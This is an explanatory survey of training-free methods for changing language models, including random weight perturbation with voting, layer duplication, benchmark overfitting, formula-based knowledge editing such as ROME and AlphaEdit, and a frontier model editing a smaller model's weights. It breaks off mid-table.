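*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) suggests that random changes can help large models after all. Its method, RandOpt, starts with one pretrained model and no donors. It makes up to 5,000 copies and adds a little random noise to all the weights of each. It then tests every copy on a small set of problems (200 in a typical run), keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote.

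In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that improved a task rose steadily with model size. The improved copies were specialists; a change that helped with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a thicket of such specialists, dense enough to find by guessing. Guessing found almost nothing around an untrained network.

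RandOpt raised the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B by 20.2 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and by 13.1 points on MATH-500. All the copies can run at the same time, and with 2,000 copies on 200 GPUs, the search took 3.2 minutes and reached 70% on Countdown. But testing 5,000 copies on 200 problems requires generating a million answers, about as many as Sakana's search.

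The result is a committee of 50 models, which takes 50 times as much compute to run as one. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the committee scored 59.7% on MATH-500 and the best single copy scored 48.5%. Gan and Isola then trained one model of this size on the committee's answers. It scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the committee and 58.8% for the original model. This extra step requires gradient training, but only about 2% as much compute as the search.

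Averaging the selected copies would take even less compute, but it loses nearly all the benefit. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 3 7B. On Countdown, the average of the copies scored 68.4%, barely above the original model's 66.6%, while a committee scored over 90%.

Dufour and colleagues doubt that the specialists are needed to explain the gains. Instead of changing the weights, they gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected and voted as before. On MATH-500 this raised OLMo's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random weight changes with the same search budget gave 74.7%. Taking a majority vote over many answers from the unchanged model, without any search, gave 77.7%. For a capable model, most of the gain seems to come from voting on varied answers. Selection mattered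 more for weaker models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached 37.4% on Countdown with RandOpt and at most 34.3% with voting alone. Dufour and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out that useful specialists exist near the original weights.

Some of the improvement also comes just from better formatting. Gan and Isola found that, for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. But a committee can solve questions in this second group without any member having a new skill, if the original model would sometimes have found the right answer.

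Evidence from fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) trained a single vector for each layer, which the model adds to every hidden state regardless of the input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. A fixed vector can hold very little knowledge, so the original models must already have been capable of most of what they appeared to learn. If so, a search that makes small random changes to the weights could find the same abilities without creating any.

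### Running the same layers twice

An even simpler search changes no weights and only repeats some of a model's layers. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes doing this in 2024 with two gaming graphics cards. Ng tried running every possible block of neighbouring layers in the 80-layer Qwen2-72B twice, one block at a time, which gave 3,241 variants including the original. Ng scored each variant on two short tests, one of difficult mental arithmetic and one of judging how strongly a person in a story would feel certain emotions.

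The best variant repeated seven layers, numbers 45 to 51. When applied to a fine-tuned version of the model, it took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tests were not used in the search. Ng lists gains of 17.72% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and 8.16% on hard mathematics. The figures are consistent only if these are relative changes. In percentage points, MuSR rose by about 3.6 and mathematics by 2.9, while instruction following fell by 1.7. The average rose by about 1.1, a small gain for a model that takes about 9% more compute per token.

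Ng's explanation is that early layers translate text into an internal form, middle layers work on it, and late layers translate it back. A middle layer's output would then be usable as input to a slightly earlier one. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng compared hidden states in Qwen3.5-27B for a few sentences in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, the hidden states for translations of the same sentence were more alike than those for different sentences in the same language, which fits this account. The account doesn't fully explain the results for the first layers. Ng found that repeating them whole does harm, but Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that repeating their attention blocks often helps.

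Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a gain from repeating a single layer in a small Qwen model after a search through 667 configurations. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times, and the model's score on a test of common sense fell whichever block they chose. Averaging the hidden states from the different passes prevented the damage, but the gains were at most about 1.4 points, close to the margin of error, and Llama 3 8B did worse on several tests.

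The most careful comparison is Microsoft's *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), which repeated nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. This raised the compute per token by 25%. The score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took only about a third longer to run than the 8B model with repeated layers, so it is the better choice for anyone with enough memory.

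Sukthanker and Cameron also fine-tuned models with a repeated block. This helped only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, which scored 48%, compared with 44% when fine-tuned without the repetition. A rule that requires no training, which makes the model stop reasoning and answer shortly before it runs out of tokens, raised the score of the model without the repetition to 54%. When both models used the rule, the advantage from repetition shrank to about two points. Much of the benefit of repetition therefore came from helping the model finish its answers. Failing to finish is the same kind of obstacle that GPT-6 Astra removed in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

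### Fitting the test used as the score

Any search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will partly select for luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates can each solve 75% of problems of a certain kind. On a set of 200 problems, chance will typically move a candidate's score about 3 points up or down. If their luck is independent, the best of the 1,000 will score about 85%, although it is no better than the rest. With 1,069 problems, the best would score about 79%.

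Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, measured how much of a search's gain is real. They used Bayesian optimisation to look for a single good copy of a model. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then predicts the score of every untried candidate and how uncertain each prediction is. It next tests a candidate whose predicted score is high or uncertain. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers built every weight change from 64 random directions, so each candidate needs only 65 numbers, one for each direction and one for the size of the change.

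When each method had to produce a single model, this search with 200 candidates performed about as well as RandOpt with 1,000. A merge recipe with six numbers should be easier to optimize, but Cendra and colleagues did not try merging. The table shows how many percentage points their models gained on the problems used for the search and on held-out problems.

| Task and model size | Gain on search problems | Gain on held-out problems |
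|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 billion | +12.7 | +9.0 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | +15.6 | +2.9 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | +19.8 | +4.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | +5.1 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +12.5 | +6.3 |
| MATH-500, 0.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | +5.8 | −0.6 |

At best, about 70% of the gain on the search problems carried over to held-out problems, and on MATH-500 none did. A better search can make this overfitting worse. On MATH-500 with the larger model, Bayesian optimisation found the highest search score, but random search produced a better model on held-out problems. In one GSM8K run, candidates with higher search scores also did better on held-out problems until the search score reached about 80%. The search score then rose to 88% with no further improvement on held-out problems.

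Ng saw a similar drop when searching for layers to repeat. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng scored thousands of layer arrangements on two tests of 16 questions, each scored from 0 to 1, and the best arrangement raised the combined score by 0.24. Ng then retested 397 of the arrangements with more than 100 questions per test, and none gained more than 0.13. The larger tests had a different mix of questions, so luck may not explain the whole drop. Ng had also tried combining several blocks and used a statistical model to rank 2 million arrangements, but in the retest, simple blocks of neighbouring layers gave the best results for the amount of computation they added.

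Sakana's Japanese model is less exposed to this problem because its recipe had only six numbers to fit and the 52.0% was measured on problems that the search never used. The team did have a related problem, because its mathematics donors had trained on GSM8K's training problems. Translations of those problems gave misleading scores, so the team built its search set from GSM8K's test problems instead. Someone who merges downloaded models often can't check what the donors trained on.

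The search works better when it tests candidates on more problems. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 problems instead of 200, the best GSM8K run improved from 71.0% to 73.5% on held-out problems and the worst from about 68% to 71%, but testing each candidate took five times as much compute. Methods like MERGE³ are limited too, because chance has a larger effect on estimates based on fewer answers. If each round's winner becomes a parent in the next and every round uses the same problems, the effects of chance can accumulate, so a long series of merges needs a steady supply of new problems.

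## Editing facts into weights by formula

Knowledge editing uses a theory of how a language model stores facts to calculate which weights to change and by how much, whereas random search can find a useful change without anyone knowing what the weights do. Researchers developed knowledge editing mainly to correct outdated or false information in a model without retraining it.

### A feed-forward block as a memory

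A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector, with one number for each neuron. The second turns that vector into something the block can add to the hidden state. If a_i is the output of neuron i and v_i is the list of its outgoing weights, the block computes, apart from a constant,

a_1 × v_1 + a_2 × v_2 + … + a_n × v_n

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared a feed-forward layer's computation to looking something up. In their account, a neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value that favours the tokens likely to come next.

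*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix, W, as one memory. The key k is the full list of neuron outputs, and the value is Wk. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower, and the value adds information about it, such as its location, to the hidden state. Changing the fact means changing W so that the same key gives a different value.

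Every layer has such a matrix, so the team needed a way to choose one. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The normal run predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. They run the prompt again with noise added to the subject's name, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved hidden state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

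In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward block's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention block's output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts as the model finishes reading the subject's name.

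Their edits also worked best in the middle layers, which supports the theory. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing works. Tracing is probably a rough guide to the right part of the network, not a reliable way to find the best layer for a particular fact.

### Calculating the change

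The team called its method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It replaces W with

W' = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where

L = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the second matrix of the chosen feed-forward block, and W' is the edited version.
- k is the key for the subject, averaged over about 50 short random openings followed by the subject's name.
- v is the new value. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's output, while changing little else about the subject.
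- C records which neurons tend to be active together in stored keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number.
- L is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by that number.

Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, one whose rows are all multiples of one another. Of all the matrices W' that make W'k exactly equal to v, the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the stored keys least overall.

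A small example shows how an edit can change outputs it wasn't meant to change. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Before the edit, the memory returns every input unchanged. The difference v − Wk is (0, 1) and the divisor is 1, so the rows of the edited matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The edited matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it also maps (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), because that input overlaps with the edited key by 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the change. If two related subjects have similar keys, an edit to one will also affect the other.

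ROME uses C to shift this damage away from common keys. Suppose that stored keys lie mostly along (0.6, 0.8), so that C is ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it. The edited matrix then sends (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.6, 0.89), much closer to the original. The damage moves to less common inputs such as (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged but this one sends to about (0, 0.36).

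Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. On neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects and should not change, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements cut this to 40.4%. These scores are generous because an answer only has to be more probable than one alternative, so choosing between the two at random would score about 50%.

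### Writing thousands of facts

ROME adds one fact at a time, and the damage builds up over many edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to write 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). GPT-J answered 26.4% of the questions about these facts correctly before the edits and 21.0% afterward. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With their new method, MEMIT, accuracy was 96.7% on the edited facts and 26.6% on unrelated questions.

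MEMIT calculates one change for the whole batch:

change in W = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Here K contains the keys of all the new facts, side by side, and R contains the differences between their new values and their old ones. C is again the summary of stored keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much old knowledge counts relative to new. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME fits the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting new values and preserving old ones. With the numbers from the first example, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), halfway to the target.

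MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. The lowest layer makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on up to the last. This keeps the change to each matrix small.

Applying the formula takes little time, but finding the new values requires gradients through the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J, or 3.2 seconds per fact, and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model with lower-precision arithmetic. Fine-tuning a model of similar size on 100 million tokens would take about three hours on one AI chip. The hardware may differ, but editing is not clearly faster than fine-tuning for adding thousands of facts.

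Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent any damage to stored knowledge. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions in which these keys have almost no component. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to those directions, which are called the null space of the stored keys.

In the two-number example, suppose every stored key lies along (0.6, 0.8). A change restricted to the direction at right angles can still send (1, 0) to (1, 1) while leaving (0.6, 0.8) exactly where it was. But it also sends (0, 1) to (0, 0.25), so the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. Real keys also have a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues had to set a threshold below which a direction counts as unused.

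After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the CounterFact edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its scores on six general language tests held up through 3,000 edits, whereas the older methods' scores fell close to zero after 2,000. But accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large drop for a method designed to preserve other knowledge.

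### Collapse after a single edit

A single edit can ruin a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of a model and measured its perplexity, which indicates how badly it predicts ordinary text. The unedited models had perplexities between 37 and 68. The researchers counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse and found that some ROME edits caused collapses in each of the three models they tested.

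The table shows test scores, in percent, before editing and after the worst edit. PIQA tests physical common sense, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a passage. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and 0% on LAMBADA.

| Model | Edits that caused collapse | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
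| GPT-J | 85 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

Fewer than 0.4% of the edits collapsed the model, so averages over many edits hide these failures. The usual check for side effects, which tests the model on a few unrelated questions, can miss them too. One collapsed copy of GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on that check.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, identifies the main cause. ROME's published code used two versions of the key in the divisor, one averaged over random openings and one without an opening. The two are usually similar, but GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent the first token of a text unusually, so the versions differ greatly when the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt. For GPT-J, the divisor averaged 12.78 in normal cases and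 0.04 in cases that caused collapse, which made the change to the weights hundreds of times too large.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, and GPT-J's highest perplexity fell from almost 26,000 to about 52. But most of the edits that had caused collapse now took effect only when other text came before the subject. Collapse after one edit therefore seems to have come mainly from a programming error, not a basic limit of editing. The 21 cases in Llama 2 differ in that their subjects end in a period, and Yang and colleagues did not explain them.

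### Decline over many edits

The damage from long series of edits is harder to fix. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time. The model lost neighbouring facts steadily at first and later failed suddenly. Editing with MEMIT erased about a third as many earlier edits as editing with ROME.

How soon a model fails depends on the facts edited. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B, which lowered its LAMBADA score from 68.1% to 67.3% with ROME and to 49.2% with MEMIT. When they used 107 facts that had caused collapse in at least one model, nearly every combination of method and model failed in fewer than 60 edits.

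AlphaEdit can handle more edits, but it also eventually fails. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results and then extended the test to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer in only 48% to 49% of cases, no better than chance. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The model also got much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones after about 5,000 edits.

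The exact breaking point is uncertain. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back to preferring the new answer in 97.8% of cases, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the model recovered or the measurement was faulty. They also found that AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model. After 2,000 zsRE edits, Gemma 2 2B answered 0.4% of the edited questions correctly, down from 10.9% before any editing. They suspect this happened because Gemma rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which the formula doesn't take into account.

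In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (January 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation for the decline. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple mappings, each taking one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. The strongest mappings in Llama 3 8B's feed-forward matrices seem to matter most for general ability. Keeping only enough of them to make up 5% of the total strength recovered about 63% of the model's performance on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Random changes to the strongest directions did severe damage, while changes of the same size to the weakest ones did little.

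The researchers then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds and tracked the strongest directions. Editing success and general ability held up in the early rounds, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20. By then, the strongest directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The edited matrices also grew. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, one common measure of matrix size had risen from 106 to almost 21,000.

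The experiment with random changes makes it plausible that one decline caused the other, though their happening together doesn't show this. The explanation also fits *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which uses artificial data and attributes lost abilities to edits that distort the arrangement of a model's hidden states.

### Repairs that last longer

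Zhang and colleagues used their explanation to design a repair called REVIVE. It takes the change that MEMIT, AlphaEdit or a similar method computes, expresses it in terms of the original matrix's singular directions, and deletes every part that involves one of the strongest directions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits, in percent.

| Method | CounterFact, rephrased prompts | CounterFact, neighbouring facts | zsRE, edited facts |
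|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

REVIVE also preserved general ability for longer. Without it, the model's GLUE score fell nearly to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, REVIVE raised editing success by an average of 75% relative to the unprotected methods, but those methods had largely failed by then, so the 86% is a better guide to how well REVIVE works. It is a large improvement, but the model still lost some general ability and did much worse on neighbouring facts.

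Most of this research edits short statements, but a useful update is often a whole passage. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides a passage into chunks and edits the key at the end of each. It looks for places to end a chunk where the key k has a large kᵀC⁻¹k, the divisor in ROME's formula, because the larger this number is, the smaller the weight change needed to store the new value. ManiEdit also discourages changes in directions that the model uses heavily, whereas AlphaEdit forbids them, and it tries to keep each new edit out of the directions that earlier edits used.

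Liu and colleagues made 500 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% at judging sentiment, fell from 83.6% to 82.5% at judging grammar, and stayed at 76.5% at recognising paraphrases. With two rival methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy fell to almost zero on all three tasks within 100 edits. With a third, MOSE, it had declined substantially by 200 edits and was close to zero by 500.

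The 500 edits are not directly comparable with REVIVE's 20,000, because each passage requires changes for several chunks. Each method's developers ran its tests. AlphaEdit also looked stable in its developers' tests, which stopped at 3,000 edits, but it failed when others made more. The newer repairs may also fail at edit counts that nobody has tested yet.

### Whether the model draws the consequences

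ROME edits a fact in only one direction, although moving the Space Needle to Paris should also change the model's answers to many related questions. According to Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. This is because the edit takes effect when the model produces the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle produces a different key. For the same reason, a question that describes the tower without naming it would probably get the old answer.

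An edit can still influence what else the model writes about the subject. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. These statements fit the new profession, but the model made them up. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible facts that have no basis. It continues the text to suit the edit rather than working out what else would have to be true.

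Success with rephrased questions also depends on how researchers measure it. In their study of ROME's collapse, Yang and colleagues defined success differently from Meng and colleagues. With their corrected version of ROME, edits to GPT-2 XL worked on 96.2% of the original prompts but only 41.9% of rephrased ones. For GPT-J, the figures were 99.8% and 50.0%. Meng and colleagues had reported 96.4% on rephrased prompts for GPT-2 XL. The different definition probably explains much of this gap, though the correction to the method may also contribute. With ManiEdit, rephrasing the question also lowered the similarity between Qwen's answers and the target text, from 73.9 to 50.8 on one set of passages.

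Suresh and Hariharan matched the original AlphaEdit paper's probability-based scores, but when they let the edited models write freely, the text was often incoherent. This matters because people ordinarily expect a model to write whole answers, not just rank two words. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining problem comes from the software or the edits.

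An edit can also change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hoelscher-Obermaier and others put text related to an edit into otherwise unrelated prompts, and the edited models' answers shifted toward the edited fact. In a long conversation, an edited subject could easily come up before an unrelated question. Testing each question separately will not detect this problem.

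### Has it made a model more capable?

None of the studies described here shows that editing facts by formula raised a model's general ability. At best, general scores stayed about the same. Fang and colleagues suggest only as future research that null-space editing could improve skills such as mathematics. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies null-space editing to what its title calls "localized commonsense reasoning" in small models, a much narrower goal than better reasoning overall.

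Editing with MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on 10,000 true facts from 26.4% to 96.7%. But the researchers had to supply every answer, and accuracy on unrelated questions did not improve.

In one apparent exception, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions rose from 37.2% to 46.3% after Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 zsRE edits to it with AlphaEdit. They don't explain the increase. The edits may have taught the model to answer in the test's short format, which would resemble the formatting gains from random weight changes. Accuracy rose only 1.4 points in Llama 3.2 3B and fell in three of the other models they added to the original tests.

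The formula is unlikely to produce a general gain because it needs a particular key, such as "Space Needle", and a known answer, such as "Paris". Solving equations involves no single subject to use as the key, and the right next token is different for every problem. Meng and colleagues studied only factual associations, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model and raised its mathematics score, it chose the changes by reasoning and experiment, without a formula for storing facts.

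## Frontier models that edit a smaller model's weights

A language model can look for faults that nobody has described to it, which a formula for editing facts cannot do. On November 2, 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work out what some small networks do from their weights, repair faulty networks and write working ones from scratch. They call this weight-space programming, and it involves no gradient training. Within weeks, other groups had repeated several of the experiments, tried editing on more tasks and compared it with fine-tuning. Their results help to show whether an edit can give a network a new ability or only let it use one it already had.

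### How Astra repaired a small Qwen model

In the best-known experiment, on Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics, Astra could use Python to inspect and change the weights. It also had a set of practice problems and could run up to 50 forward passes to test its ideas.

A "forward pass" in these budgets is a request to test the model, which can take a lot of computation. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, followed the same framework and let Astra ask for up to 512 answers per request, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Fifty requests of that size would generate about 840 million tokens. That would take as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the same model on 280 million tokens, not counting Astra's own computation. Actual searches take less because many requests are small.

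Astra traced Qwen's repetitive output to one direction that the feed-forward blocks of two layers were adding to the hidden state. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights. According to Maier, this raised Qwen's score on GSM8K from 13.8% to 67.1% and also raised its score on MATH-500.

On MATH-500, unfinished answers fell from 93% to 33%, which is enough to explain the gain in accuracy. Before the edit, about 7% of answers finished and 7.9% were correct, so almost every finished answer was probably right. Afterward, 67% finished and 48.1% were correct, which is about 72% of the finished ones. Finished answers became less accurate on average, probably because Qwen now also finished harder problems. There is no sign in these figures that it got better at mathematics. Astra's failure to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, also suggests that the gain came from finishing more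 answers.

The result is unusually well documented. The MIT team released every prompt, reply and piece of code, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and evaluated it again. But the MIT team ran the experiment only once at each request limit, and the scores didn't rise steadily with the number of requests. On IFEval, for example, the score was 49.0% with 10 requests, 39.9% with 25 and 62.3% with 50.

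Changing Qwen's sampling settings, which control how it picks each token, may be an easier way to get better answers than editing its weights. Qwen's documentation warns that the model tends to loop under the settings used in this experiment. Curtis Pyke reports that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings, in an analysis cited by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

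### Subtracting a direction from the weights

The second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, has one column for each neuron, which holds that neuron's outgoing weights. Let u be the unwanted direction, scaled to have a length of 1. Removing it replaces W with

W' = W − a u uᵀ W

Here uᵀW is a row of numbers, one per neuron, that measure how strongly each neuron pushes the hidden state along u. Multiplying u by this row gives the part of each column of W that lies along u, and a sets how much of that part to remove.

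Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron's outgoing weights are (5, 5). The push along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the part of the weights along u is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). With a = 1, the edit subtracts all of that part, leaving (0.8, −0.6). The new weights don't push along u, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and their effect at right angles to u doesn't change. With a = 0.5, half of the push remains, and with a = 2, the push reverses.

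The block's output changes in the same way. If k is the list of neuron outputs, then

W'k = Wk − a u (uᵀWk)

Interpretability researchers often do this while a model is running by subtracting a direction from its hidden states, which is a form of activation steering. Writing the subtraction into the weights makes it permanent and adds no computation.

The operation is therefore not new. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes an earlier method, ThinkEdit, that changes attention weights along a direction separating short reasoning from long. Astra's contribution was to find a suitable direction, the layers to edit and the right strength. Maier points out that the MIT team didn't compare the result with a standard method for removing a direction.

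Astra seems to have applied the operation to only a few neurons. Each neuron in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 outgoing weights, so 131,072 weights would cover 128 of the 7,168 neurons in the two layers.

### Sixteen more searches

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches in which Astra edited either Qwen3.5-0.8B or the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B. Each search targeted one of seven tests and allowed 50 requests. Astra had access only to practice questions, and at the end it could submit an edit or keep the original weights.

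The best mathematics edit changed 1,023 weights, all belonging to a single neuron in the small model's last layer. Astra took the average output vector for words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "However", and subtracted the average for words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted the resulting direction from the neuron's outgoing weights. When the neuron is active, the edited model is less likely to output a word that starts another round of doubts.

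Astra compared this edit with several alternatives on 48 practice problems. The model solved 6 before the edit and 20 after it. It solved 10 with a random direction of the same size, 4 with the neuron switched off, and none with the direction reversed at half strength, so the direction seems to matter. On 64 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the model solved none before or after the edit.

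The table shows percentage scores on held-out questions. A star marks an edit that Astra discarded because it could not confirm the gain on further practice questions.

| Test | 0.8 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
| SciBench (science calculations) | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
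| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17 → 35.07* | 82.89 → 82.15* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 → 10.81* | 34.57 → 33.46* |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

The small model improved a lot on three tests and hardly at all on general knowledge and medicine. The edit designed for mathematics also raised its SciBench score to 21.48%, higher than the edit designed for SciBench did. Removing an obstacle common to mathematics and science problems, such as endless doubting, would explain this better than new knowledge of science.

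The larger model had less to repair. In a bigger test on practice questions, its IFEval edit led to 32 more correct answers out of 1,920 and 56 fewer unfinished ones, so the entire gain could come from finishing more answers. The SciCode gain amounts to one more solved problem out of 65. The SciBench gain, about 18 problems out of 580, is more interesting but comes from a single search.

Hu and colleagues also ran the mathematics search on the small model three times, with gains of 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The searches were not exact repeats, because the weakest one began with instructions to focus on loops, but the result can clearly vary a lot for one model and one test. The number of changed weights was a poor predictor of the gain. The best edit changed about 1,000 weights and the worst about 1 million.

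### Repairing and writing small networks

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a small network that controls a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping over a ramp, and the network failed all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights in one edit, without any tools, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. The measurement is solid but covers only one task and one edit.

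For three simplified Atari games, Astra wrote a network's weights from scratch in a single reply. It had the rules of the games but couldn't run the network. The table compares its networks with ones the MIT team trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps.

| Game | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
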